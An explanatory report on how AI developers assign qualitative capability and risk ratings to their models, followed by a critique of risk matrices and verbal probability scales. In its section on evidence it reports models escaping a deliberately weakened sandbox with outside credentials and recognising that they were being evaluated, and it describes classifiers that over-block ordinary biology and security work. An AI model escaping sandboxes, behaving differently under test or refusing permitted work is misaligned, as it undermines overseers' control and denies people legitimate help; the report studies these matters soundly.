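# Bias in AI developers' own qualitative ratings of model capability and risk

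## How do AI developers rate the capabilities and risks of their own models?

Companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model for dangerous abilities before they release it. These include helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computers, and taking over the work of AI research. The tests produce scores, transcripts and expert opinions. Company staff weigh these results and assign a named category, such as "High", "CB-1" or "very low risk", which is usually the basis for the decision about safeguards. A judgement expressed as a category rather than a number is a qualitative rating. The categories form an ordinal scale, which means the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them.

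A developer's staff rate its models under a frontier safety framework, a published document in which the developer describes the abilities it considers dangerous and commits to precautions for models that have them. The framework mainly relies on capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which the developer says it will apply stronger safeguards. The developer reports the results in a system card, an account of one model's tests published around the time of its release. Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report covering all its models. The same developer therefore writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and sells the model.

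### Three rating schemes

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels that matter for release. A model is rated "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI applies the levels separately to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The company must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High, and must also have them during development if the model is rated Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a rating, and the company's leadership decides.

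OpenAI did not rate any model Critical until 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet that level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated it Critical. The paper explains that this means the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without someone guiding each step. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds.

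Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarizes CB-1 as concerning weapons that already exist and CB-2 as concerning the creation of novel ones. Another threshold concerns automated AI research. Anthropic asks whether a model could substitute for its research scientists and engineers, and whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In addition to these yes-or-no thresholds, Anthropic gives an overall label to the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. As of November 2026, the label is "low".

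Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases that one word on eight claims, most of which are also verbal estimates. For example, Anthropic considers it "unlikely" that models have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" that they have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone undetected. These claims rest on several layers of sub-claims. Anthropic also reworded its thresholds for AI research and novel weapons in the report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), worries that the new weapons wording covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts and leaves out other routes. Rewording a threshold also makes ratings from before and after the change harder to compare, because a model's position relative to the threshold can change even if the model doesn't.

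Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its distinctive feature is an early-warning test, in which evaluators set an alert threshold below the critical level so that the company has time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for the framework's first cybersecurity level but not the level itself. The size of the gap between the two depends on a judgement about how fast models improve between rounds of tests.

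The three scales have no common unit, so readers can't tell from the documents whether OpenAI's "High" in biology is above or below Anthropic's CB-1.

### Capability and risk

A capability rating is a judgement of what a model can do, while a risk rating is a judgement of how much harm to expect, given the model's use and safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of the company's most capable models. Fable is for general use and has added safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is the same model with fewer of them. Any rating of the underlying ability therefore applies to both, but the risk depends on which one a given person can access.

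A rough formula shows what a risk rating needs on top of a test score. Along one pathway to harm, the added risk is about

n × (p₁ − p₀) × h

where n is the number of people who try, p₀ their chance of success without the model, p₁ their chance with the model as deployed, and h the harm if they succeed. The difference p₁ − p₀ is the uplift: how much the model improves a person's success at a task over what they could do without it. A laboratory can measure something like p₁ on a harmless stand-in task. It cannot measure n, and has only historical cases and reasoning to go on for h. So a developer can get the capability right and the risk wrong, or reach a sound risk rating by way of two errors that cancel.

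### From test to label: Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released its newest pair of models on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The system card describes a biology exercise that shows how a rating forms. Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Participants used the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders scored their reports. No report to date has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, though a team of bacteriophage experts produced the best report overall. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5 two months earlier. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have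 finished within 16 hours without the model. However, Anthropic noted that the model cited literature of only shallow relevance and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. The company concluded that the model does not cross CB-2.

This process relies on opinion from an early stage. The 15 days are the graders' guess about work that nobody did, and the participants' statements are guesses about themselves. A control group without the model would measure the same quantity directly. Someone then has to decide whether 3 out of 10 and 15 days amount to a yes or a no. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict on CB-2 but asks what higher number would have reversed it. The question matters because the graders' estimate rose by almost 80 per cent between two releases and the label did not change. The unchanged label may well be correct, since a feasibility score of 3 is low, but unless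 the threshold is set beforehand in the units of the test, an outsider cannot tell whether a model is well below it or just under it.

In the card, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold for AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The next day, the company filed an amended prospectus for its share offering, in which it declared the same threshold met. The two statements are compatible because the policy applies where Anthropic will "observe or expect" the specified acceleration, and the company based the filing on the models it expects, not on those it has. Still, someone who read only the card would have come away with the opposite rating from someone who read only the prospectus.

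Mowshowitz argues that the threshold had already been met. He cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, of a roughly 1.9-fold acceleration inside Anthropic. He also cites a point estimate of 1.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28; 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model gave 2 or more. METR's figure refers to a later internal model, so it does not show whether Mythos 5.2 met the threshold. But the interval includes values on both sides of the threshold, so it supports neither "met" nor "not met" with any confidence, and the scheme allows only those two ratings.

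Outside testers contribute findings, but Anthropic assigns the labels. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that METR, the British government's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination. The August risk report also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, the company's own model.

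Because Anthropic treats its models as having CB-1 capabilities, it deploys them with expanded biological safeguards. In Fable 5.2, automatic classifiers block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research tasks, and an older model answers instead. Organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos through a verification programme. A CB-2 rating would have required a new argument about weapons that do not yet exist.

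### What counts as evidence

Developers draw on several kinds of evidence, and each needs somebody's judgement at a different point.

Benchmarks score models on a fixed set of problems. Help Net Security reported that on an Anthropic benchmark of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3 per cent. The scoring is mechanical, but choosing the problems takes judgement, as does deciding how far success with known flaws predicts success with unknown ones.

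In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model or break its safeguards. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak (a way of talking a model past its restrictions). The strength of such a finding depends on how thorough the search was. Test results also depend on capability elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it poor tools and too little time. In both kinds of testing, someone has to judge when the effort has been sufficient.

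Uplift trials come closest to measuring how much a model helps people do a dangerous task. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the results. The researchers still choose the participants, the harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one they cannot ethically run, and how large a difference should count. Staff surveys are cheaper, but their results consist entirely of opinion. A company asks employees who use the model daily whether it could do a colleague's job.

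Monitoring continues after the tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse once customers have it. Monitoring shows how a model behaves in real use, but reviewers must decide which incidents count as warnings. Test results are easier to count but may not reflect how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 per cent of more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 had done so in 39 per cent. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder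 to predict. The drop may reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both, so reviewers must judge how much it should count towards a rating of "low".

### Errors in both directions

Under-rating means placing a model in a lower category than the full evidence would support, and over-rating means placing it in a higher one. Either can happen by accident. Bias is error that leans in one direction on average, unlike random variation between judges.

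Suppose a company makes 100 ratings and gets 20 wrong. If 10 are too low and 10 too high, the errors are random rather than biased. If all 20 are too low, the error rate is the same, but the ratings are biased. Pooling the answers of more judges reduces random error, because independent errors cancel out, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share. It can even make matters worse by making a biased answer look like a consensus. A single disputed label, such as the one on AI research for Mythos 5.2, is not enough to show bias in either direction. Detecting bias requires a series of ratings and some later standard to compare them with.

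A developer that under-rates a model releases it with weaker protection than its abilities call for. The people harmed may have no connection with the company, and the developer cannot take back help the model has already given. Over-rating also harms people, though less visibly. A classifier may refuse a biologist's ordinary question or prevent a security team from testing its own network. Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and says the new safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, a large share of the earlier blocks did not improve safety. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic accepted a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false alarms. At OpenAI, concern about Astra delayed research. Free Press Journal reported that a significant number of workloads stayed paused until they could meet a stricter security standard.

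Under-rating a model and over-rating it seldom do equal harm, which complicates the idea of a correct label. Let p be the probability that a model belongs in the higher category, U the loss from under-rating it and O the loss from over-rating it. The lower label has an expected loss of pU and the higher label (1 − p)O, so the higher label is the better choice whenever p is greater than O/(O + U). If a missed danger does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should choose the higher category at any probability above 5 per cent. Roughly 19 in 20 of the models placed there at a probability just above 5 per cent would not belong there, even though nobody had misjudged anything. Developers sometimes assign a higher category as a precaution, only because they cannot rule it out. Counting such a label as a mistaken belief would confuse a decision about potential losses with an estimate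 of ability.

### When the tests stop separating models

Developers need little discretion to turn a weak model's test results into a rating. If a model fails a test that is easier than the dangerous task, despite honest elicitation, it cannot do the dangerous task either. Passing the test doesn't show that the model can do the dangerous task, since it may manage the easier version and fail the real one. Once models routinely pass, the test is saturated, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish safe from dangerous levels of capability. Mowshowitz describes ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software, as essentially saturated after Mythos 5.2.

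By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is dangerous after a test equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of the observed score if the model is dangerous and divided by the probability of that score if it is safe. When both kinds of model would score 95 per cent, that score is about equally likely either way, so it barely changes the odds the staff started with. The score in the system card is still accurate, but it gives little evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

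In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic gave less weight to thresholds that a test can rule in or out and more to an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model assessed under that version. Anthropic made judgement calls where the model had saturated many concrete evaluations. These calls have become harder. In the *Claude Fable 5* card of June 2026, Anthropic described its decision against CB-2 as "much less clear" than for earlier models. Its overall risk labels have also varied. Anthropic called the alignment risk low in that card, wrote in the Claude Opus 5 card in July that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low risk, and by September was again using "low" for its models.

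In early 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 as very low because it judged that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated by then. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the capability rating, and therefore the risk rating, rested primarily on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

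## How can a rating scale put risks in the wrong order?

Staff can interpret every test correctly and still publish a misleading rating, because the scale can add errors when they turn a judgement into a category. Risk analysts have studied these errors mainly in the risk matrix, a table with categories of probability along one side and categories of severity along the other. To rate a leaking fuel tank, an analyst chooses a row such as "unlikely" and a column such as "severe", and the cell where they meet gives the rating. The cells are usually green for acceptable risks, yellow for risks to watch and red for risks that must be reduced.

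Organisations use matrices to rank risks in fields as different as road building and counter-terrorism, and several national and international standards encourage this. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, compared the resulting ratings with expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. A 10 per cent chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $100,000. Cox showed that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes (range compression) and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one (ranking reversal).

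### A matrix with four cells

Both errors appear even in a two-by-two matrix, the smallest possible. Suppose probability p and severity s each run from 0 to 1, and both scales are divided at 0.5. A risk is High if it is above 0.5 on both scales, Medium if it is above 0.5 on only one, and Low otherwise.

| Risk | p | s | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.240 | Low |
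| B | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0051 | Medium |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Low |
| D | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.485 | Medium |
| E | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.260 | High |

The matrix places B above A, although A's expected loss is 47 times larger. B is just over the cutoff for probability and A is just under the cutoffs on both scales, but the rating doesn't depend on how far a risk is from a cutoff. Among the higher ratings, E is likewise placed above D, even though D is the larger risk. The matrix also gives A and C the same rating, Low, when A is a risk about 2,400 times larger, which is an example of range compression.

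How often this matters depends on which risks an analyst compares. Suppose every combination of p and s is equally likely. Then a quarter of risks are High, a quarter are Low and half are Medium. Every High risk has an expected loss above about 0.25 and every Low risk has one below it, so the labels always put a High risk and a Low risk in the right order. No other pair of labels guarantees this. High–Low pairs make up 12.5 per cent of all pairs (2 × ¼ × ¼). Cox calls this problem poor resolution and suggests that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs.

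A comparison without a guarantee can still be right. With the same evenly distributed risks, the four-cell matrix correctly orders about 83 per cent of Low–Medium pairs and 98 per cent of Medium–High pairs. If the analyst tosses a coin whenever two risks have the same label, about 76 per cent of all comparisons are correct, well above the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin every time.

### When the matrix does worse than chance

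The 76 per cent depends on probability and severity being unrelated. Now suppose that the more severe events are also the less probable ones, and that every risk lies on the line s = 0.75 − p. The expected loss is then

p × s = p(0.75 − p)

which is zero at both ends of the line and highest in the middle, at 0.141 when p = 0.375. A risk on this line is Low only if p and s are both below 0.5, which means that p lies between 0.25 and 0.5. At both of those limits the expected loss is 0.125, so every Low risk has an expected loss between 0.125 and 0.141. Every other risk on the line is Medium, with an expected loss of 0.125 or less. There are no High risks, because p and s would have to add up to more than 1.

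Every Low risk is therefore at least as large as every Medium one, so whenever the matrix gives two risks different labels, it puts them in the wrong order. If p takes all values from 0 to 0.75 equally often, a third of the risks are Low and two thirds are Medium. Four ninths of pairs then have different labels and are ranked wrongly. The other five ninths are ties, and tossing a coin would order half of them correctly, so about 28 per cent of all comparisons come out right. Cox calls such matrices "worse than useless", since tossing a coin for every pair would be right half the time.

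The negative relationship is common, although an exact line is artificial. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect it in many, if not most, situations where people use matrices. One reason is that safety work concentrates on the most serious hazards and makes them rarer.

The worse-than-chance result also depends on expected loss being the right measure of risk. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) argues that a measure of risk must include how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome. Someone who especially fears disasters might multiply p by the square of s. On the line above, a Medium risk at (0.20, 0.55) would then score 0.061 and a Low risk at (0.45, 0.30) would score 0.041, so the matrix would order them correctly. The reversal of A and B holds under a much wider range of risk measures,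 because the two are almost equally probable and A is far more severe. With severity squared, A's risk is more than 2,000 times B's.

### What a consistent matrix would look like

Cox also derived three minimum conditions that a risk matrix must meet to agree with expected loss. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 post on the blog Eight to Late, explains them.

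Weak consistency requires every risk in the top category to be larger than every risk in the bottom one. Betweenness requires that a small increase in both probability and severity never moves a risk directly from the bottom category to the top. Consistent colouring requires equal risks to have equal ratings. No matrix can fully meet this condition, because points with equal expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, while the borders between cells are vertical or horizontal. Cox therefore applies it only to the top and bottom categories.

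The four-cell matrix meets weak consistency but fails betweenness, because a small increase from (0.49, 0.49) to (0.51, 0.51) moves a risk straight from Low to High.

The conditions leave little freedom in how a matrix is coloured. A red cell can never share an edge with a green one. A curve of equal risk through the middle of the shared edge would slope, so part of the green cell would lie above it and part of the red cell below it, making some green risks larger than some red ones. By a similar argument, no cell in the lowest row or column can be red. A matrix therefore needs at least three colours. Under all three conditions, the lowest row and column must be entirely green, and the second-lowest row and column can't contain any red. This leaves only one possible pattern for a three-by-three matrix, with a single red cell in the corner where probability and severity are highest. A four-by-four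 matrix has four red cells in that corner, with yellow cells between them and the green row and column.

Even this pattern only guarantees the right order between green and red risks. In a three-by-three matrix with equal bands, a risk with probability 0.33 and the worst possible severity, 1.00, is green. A risk with probability 0.34 and severity 0.34 is yellow, though the green risk is almost three times larger. An organisation that worries mainly about rare disasters would have to make its lowest probability band very narrow.

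### Errors in working matrices

Few real matrices satisfy Cox's conditions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed how the oil and gas industry uses risk matrices in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014). They searched OnePetro, a database of petroleum-industry papers, and found 527 results. They removed 120 papers from before 2000, kept the 68 that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, and then dropped those that repeated the same example, which left 30. The sample therefore represents the published advice of people who favour matrices, and everyday practice may be better or worse.

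All 30 papers violated at least one of Cox's conditions. In eight of them, the matrix allowed a yellow risk to have a larger expected loss than any of the red ones. Range compression affected every paper. In the review's main example, the top cost category starts at $20 million, so a $20 million loss falls in the same category as a $50 billion loss, roughly what the 2010 Macondo blowout cost BP. None of the papers mentioned the method's known weaknesses.

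Thomas and colleagues also found that a ranking can depend on whether worse categories get higher or lower numbers, which should make no difference. Many companies number the categories on each side of the matrix and multiply the two numbers to get a risk score. Of the 30 papers, 25 gave worse categories higher numbers and five gave them lower numbers. Thomas and colleagues applied both conventions to three things that can go wrong when a well loses drilling fluid. The table also shows expected losses, calculated from the single cost figures they assumed in a later test.

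| Outcome | Probability | Assumed cost | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (ranked 1st) | 2 × 3 = 6 (ranked 2nd) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (ranked 2nd) | 4 × 2 = 8 (ranked 3rd) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (ranked 3rd) | 5 × 1 = 5 (ranked 1st) |

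The blowout ranks last under one convention and first under the other, even though the underlying judgments are the same. This happens because the scores are multiplied. Numbers on an ordinal scale only give an order, so a 6 does not mean twice as bad as a 3. When 6 is the worst score, two fairly high scores give a larger product than one very high and one low score. When 1 is the worst score, a single 1 keeps the product small and moves the risk to the top.

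The borders between categories can also change the ranking. The reviewers widened and narrowed the cost bands under the convention that 1 is worst. Raising the start of the top band from $8.1 million to about $13.4 million moved the blowout from last place to first. The reviewers found no established rule for choosing between such borders, and many companies use the ones in their own manuals.

A scale can also put risks in the wrong order if it rates the severity of a single event and ignores how the harm adds up. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, recounts an example from Cox based on an American military standard. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, but the standard rates severity by the size of a single spill, so the ten-pound fault gets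 the higher rating. Over a week, the small spills total 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much.

A rating scale can reverse the order of two risks even without a matrix. In *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, Rozell (2015) considers two imaginary biological agents that analysts score from 1 to 6 for accessibility, transmissibility and virulence. Scores of 3 or 4 count as medium, and 5 or 6 as high. Agent A scores 3, 3 and 6, and agent B scores 4, 4 and 4. In words, A is medium, medium and high, while B is medium on everything, so A looks worse. But if the three scores are multiplied, A comes to 54 and B to 64, so B is worse. If they are added, both come to 12. The labels hide the difference between A's medium scores, which are at the bottom of the band, and B's, which are at the top.

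These examples were chosen to show that reversal can happen. Vatanpour and her co-authors tested the problem on 12 real infections that a patient could catch from a blood transfusion in Canada. Severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81, which should make reversal more likely. The Low category showed clear range compression, with risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but no Low infection had a larger calculated risk than a Medium one. The researchers produced a reversal only after adding hypothetical hazards generated from a curve fitted to the data. The lack of reversal among the real infections is weak reassurance, because only two of the 12 were Medium, none were higher, and the severity figures were the researchers' own judgements. The results do suggest that range compression is routine, while reversal depends on the mix of hazards.

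### Which flaws carry over to AI ratings?

Most ratings of AI models come from capability thresholds, and a threshold on a single scale cannot reverse an order. If one model is above the line and another is below it, the first is more capable, provided that staff measured both correctly. Cox's worse-than-chance result doesn't apply because it needs two scales, and the problem with multiplied scores doesn't apply because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind's schemes have no category numbers to multiply. Thresholds also have a different purpose from matrices. A drilling company uses its matrix to decide which hazard to deal with first, whereas OpenAI uses "High" to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. For that decision, it may not matter which of two High models is more dangerous.

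Range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating, applies fully to developers' ratings. Suppose one model raises a group's chance of building a weapon by 1 in 100,000, another raises it by 1 in 1,000, and both fall short of the threshold. With the same number of groups and the same harm from success, the second model adds 100 times as much risk, yet both are rated "threshold not crossed". The same problem occurs at the top of the scale. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so a later model could be far more dangerous than Astra and still have the same label. Developers and readers who follow only the labels will therefore tend to underestimate how much a series of models has changed.

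Labels for overall risk, such as Anthropic's "low" for misalignment, are also difficult to add up, because no fixed number of low risks makes a medium one. Vatanpour and her co-authors note that the International Organization for Standardization lists this among the limitations of risk matrices. Suppose a company releases ten models and rates the risk of catastrophe from each as low. If "low" means 1 in a million, and the risks are independent, the total risk is about 1 in 100,000. If it means 1 in 1,000, the same ten labels add up to about 1 in 100. Reversal is less of a concern for Anthropic's label, because it covers only catastrophes. Their severity is always near the top of the scale, so the rating depends mainly on probability.

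The opposite problem occurs near a threshold, where small differences look large. Under Anthropic's doubling threshold for AI research, accelerations of 1.9 and 2.1 would get different ratings, while accelerations of 1.1 and 1.9 would get the same one. A small measurement error near the threshold can therefore change the rating. Krisper describes a similar jump in car safety, where engineers give each hazard a grade that determines how rigorously they must develop the part. One disputed input can halve the development effort by moving a borderline hazard from grade D to grade C.

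A scale can also put risks in the wrong order when a threshold requires several abilities at once. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, requires a model both to find unknown flaws and to work out how to exploit them without help. Suppose testers score three abilities from 0 to 1, and a model crosses the threshold only if it scores at least 0.5 on each. A model that scores 0.51 on all three crosses it, but one that scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.49 doesn't. If the danger is proportional to the product of the scores, the products are 0.13 and 0.44, so the model below the threshold is more than three times as dangerous.

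Compared with a cut-off of 0.125 on the product, this rule can under-rate a model but never over-rate it. A model that scores at least 0.5 on everything has a product of at least 0.125, but a model can also exceed 0.125 while scoring below 0.5 on at least one ability, and the rule leaves it out. If the three scores were independent and evenly distributed, about 34 per cent of models would exceed 0.125, and only 12.5 per cent would meet all three conditions. A rule that required only one of the three abilities would include every model with a product above 0.125, but also many with a lower one. A developer can therefore build under-rating or over-rating into a threshold, before anyone has tested a model, by joining its conditions with "and" or "or".

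The size of this bias in practice is uncertain. General improvements in a model tend to raise several abilities together, so lopsided models are rarer than in the calculation. The product may also be the wrong measure. If a skilled attacker can supply whatever the model lacks, a model that falls just short on one condition may be almost as dangerous as one that meets them all, and a scale that requires every condition will rate its risk too low. Requiring every condition is correct if harm is impossible without the missing ability.

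Readers can also get the order of risks wrong by treating a capability rating as a risk rating. This resembles the fuel-spill example, because a capability rating leaves out how many people use the model. A developer might give a model above a threshold only to a small group of vetted customers. If ten of them try to misuse it, and it raises each one's chance of success by 2 percentage points, the expected number of additional successes is 0.2. If a weaker model below the threshold is open to everyone, 1,000 people try to misuse it, and it raises each one's chance by half a percentage point, the expected number is 5, or 25 times as many. Strict safeguards on the most capable models make this pattern more likely because they reduce access to those models.

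### Are matrices still useful for quick sorting and discussion?

Many practitioners know about these flaws and use matrices anyway. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* lists advantages that include a quick view of the most significant issues and a picture that non-specialists can understand. In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017) defends matrices more fully, arguing that no tool can reliably order every pair of risks, that a risk in the top ten needs attention whether it is third or fourth, and that the discussion around a matrix is sometimes more useful than the rating. He adds that most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix on its own. Talbot also promotes his own risk-assessment software in the article, but his arguments don't depend on it.

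The claim about sorting is partly right. A matrix that satisfies weak consistency separates the largest risks from the smallest, and the four-cell matrix was right about three times in four when probability and severity were unrelated. An organisation that had to review 200 hazards in an afternoon could reasonably use such a matrix to find the obvious emergencies and trivialities. The claim is weaker for the risks in between. In the drilling example, the choice of numbering moved a blowout between first and last place, which is a much bigger difference than between third and fourth. Adding the two category numbers can also give different priorities from multiplying them, although Talbot writes that the priorities are the same. On his five-point scales, a risk rated 1 and 5 ranks above one rated 2 and 3 when the ratings are added (6 against 5), but below it when they are multiplied (5 against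 6).

In saying that every tool makes mistakes, he also overlooks the information lost when analysts convert estimates into categories. An analyst who has estimates of probability and severity can always work out the category later, but nobody can recover the estimates from the category. Defenders reply that the estimates often don't exist. Wall answers that the experts who fill in a matrix still have to judge probability and outcome, and that they would be more useful helping to build a quantitative model. Such numbers might not improve ratings of AI, though, since precise-looking estimates can also be wrong.

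*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,699 people in total, in which matrices were not always better than text for communicating risk. According to *The Risk Matrix*, a Winton Centre leaflet from the same research, members of the public got 7 of 18 comparisons between risks right with one common design and 11 with another. A clearer layout evidently helps, but 7 mistakes in 18 is still a lot for a tool whose main attraction is that people can understand it at a glance.

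Thomas and his co-authors concede that a risk matrix may be better than nothing, because anything that makes people talk about risks will help. But when practitioners at a presentation of the review defended matrices as communication tools, Bratvold replied that matrices lead to "the wrong conversation", according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. A fair test would compare teams that discuss the same hazards with and without a matrix, and check their decisions against what happened. The reviewers knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Their own evidence concerns the ranking of risks, so it doesn't show how often real companies have made worse decisions because of a matrix.

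Vatanpour and her co-authors would keep matrices provided that the results inform decisions rather than determine them. AI developers often break this condition by design, because they commit to particular safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold. Such a commitment is useful because it is harder to abandon than a discussion when a release is due. But unless somebody examines the evidence behind a rating, an error in it can directly give the model the wrong safeguards.

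Talbot accepts that no two people understand the words on a rating scale in the same way, and he asks for definitions precise enough that people working separately arrive at similar ratings.

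## Do people mean the same thing by "very low", "unlikely" or "significant"?

In March 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates told policymakers that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the office, what odds he had in mind, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

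Kent then asked the members of the board that had approved the estimate what odds they had in mind. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance of an attack. The members had agreed on a phrase, but their probabilities differed by as much as a factor of four. No attack came, but that doesn't show who was right, because every answer allowed for that outcome.

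Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded by assigning numerical ranges to words. "Probable" would mean 75 per cent, give or take 12, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7 per cent, give or take 5. Other organisations have since written different scales. In the current standard for American intelligence analysis, "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses "unlikely" for anything below 33 per cent and "about as likely as not" for 33 to 66 per cent. An American intelligence analyst would therefore call a 40 per cent chance "unlikely", while the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not".

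### Does a published definition help?

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por tested whether readers use the definitions of probability terms that the IPCC prints in its reports. They gave 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some participants saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range next to the word in the sentence.

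Participants' answers leaned towards the middle of the scale. They gave "very likely" a lower probability than the panel's definition of above 90 per cent, and "very unlikely" a higher one than its definition of below 10 per cent. Their answers also varied with their politics and their views on climate change. Adding numbers to the sentence brought the answers closer to the official definitions and to each other, whatever participants believed about climate change. In 2014 Budescu and a larger team reported the same pattern in 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages.

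The scale itself may cause part of the lean towards the middle. If a term means "below 10 per cent", a careless answer has far more room to be too high than too low, so random mistakes raise the average. This doesn't explain why printing the numbers helped, because both groups answered on the same scale. The participants were members of the public reading isolated sentences, and a specialist who reads a whole risk report may do better. But the members of Kent's board were specialists who had written the document themselves, and they still disagreed about what its wording meant.

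These results suggest that readers will tend to take an undefined "very low" to mean a higher probability than the writer intended, and that readers who already fear AI will imagine a higher one than those who don't. Borrowing an existing scale would not solve the problem. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1 per cent. This is severe range compression, because a 1-in-200 chance of catastrophe and a 1-in-a-million chance would both get that label.

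### Rating the same security flaw twice

Perhaps experts would agree if they answered a series of precise questions instead of choosing a word. Computer security analysts do this with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which asks multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account first, and how much data the attack exposes. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, and each range of scores has a label. In version 3.1, 7.0 to 8.9 is High and 9.0 or more is Critical.

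*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users. Participants answered some of the system's questions inconsistently for common kinds of flaw, including the top three on a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. When 59 participants later rated the same flaws again, 68 per cent gave different severity ratings.

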